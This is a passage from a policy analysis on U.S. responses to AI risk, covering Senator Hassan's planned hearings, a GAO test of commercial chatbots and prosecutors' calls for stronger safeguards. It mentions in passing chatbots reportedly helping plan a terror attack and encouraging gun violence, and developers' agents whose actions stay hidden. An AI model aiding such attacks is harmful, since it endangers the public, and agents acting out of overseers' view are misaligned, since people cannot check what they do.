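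Legislators have concentrated on misuse. Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to investigate and will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. She plans to hold one of the committee's first hearings on AI risks. In CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), she says that unless Congress acts, a major attack planned with AI is a question of "when — not if". MeriTalk reports that she wants Congress to pass legislation quickly. Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that on 3 December, state and local prosecutors also urged AI companies to expand their safeguards.

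Because GAO tested four commercial chatbots, Congress may be inclined to require better refusals from companies that sell such chatbots. Such a law could stop some careless attackers, but it wouldn't make a hospital's computers more secure or reveal what a developer's own agents were doing. It would also do little about open-weight models, which could begin to match Astra's hacking ability in the same month as the hearings if the present delay holds.
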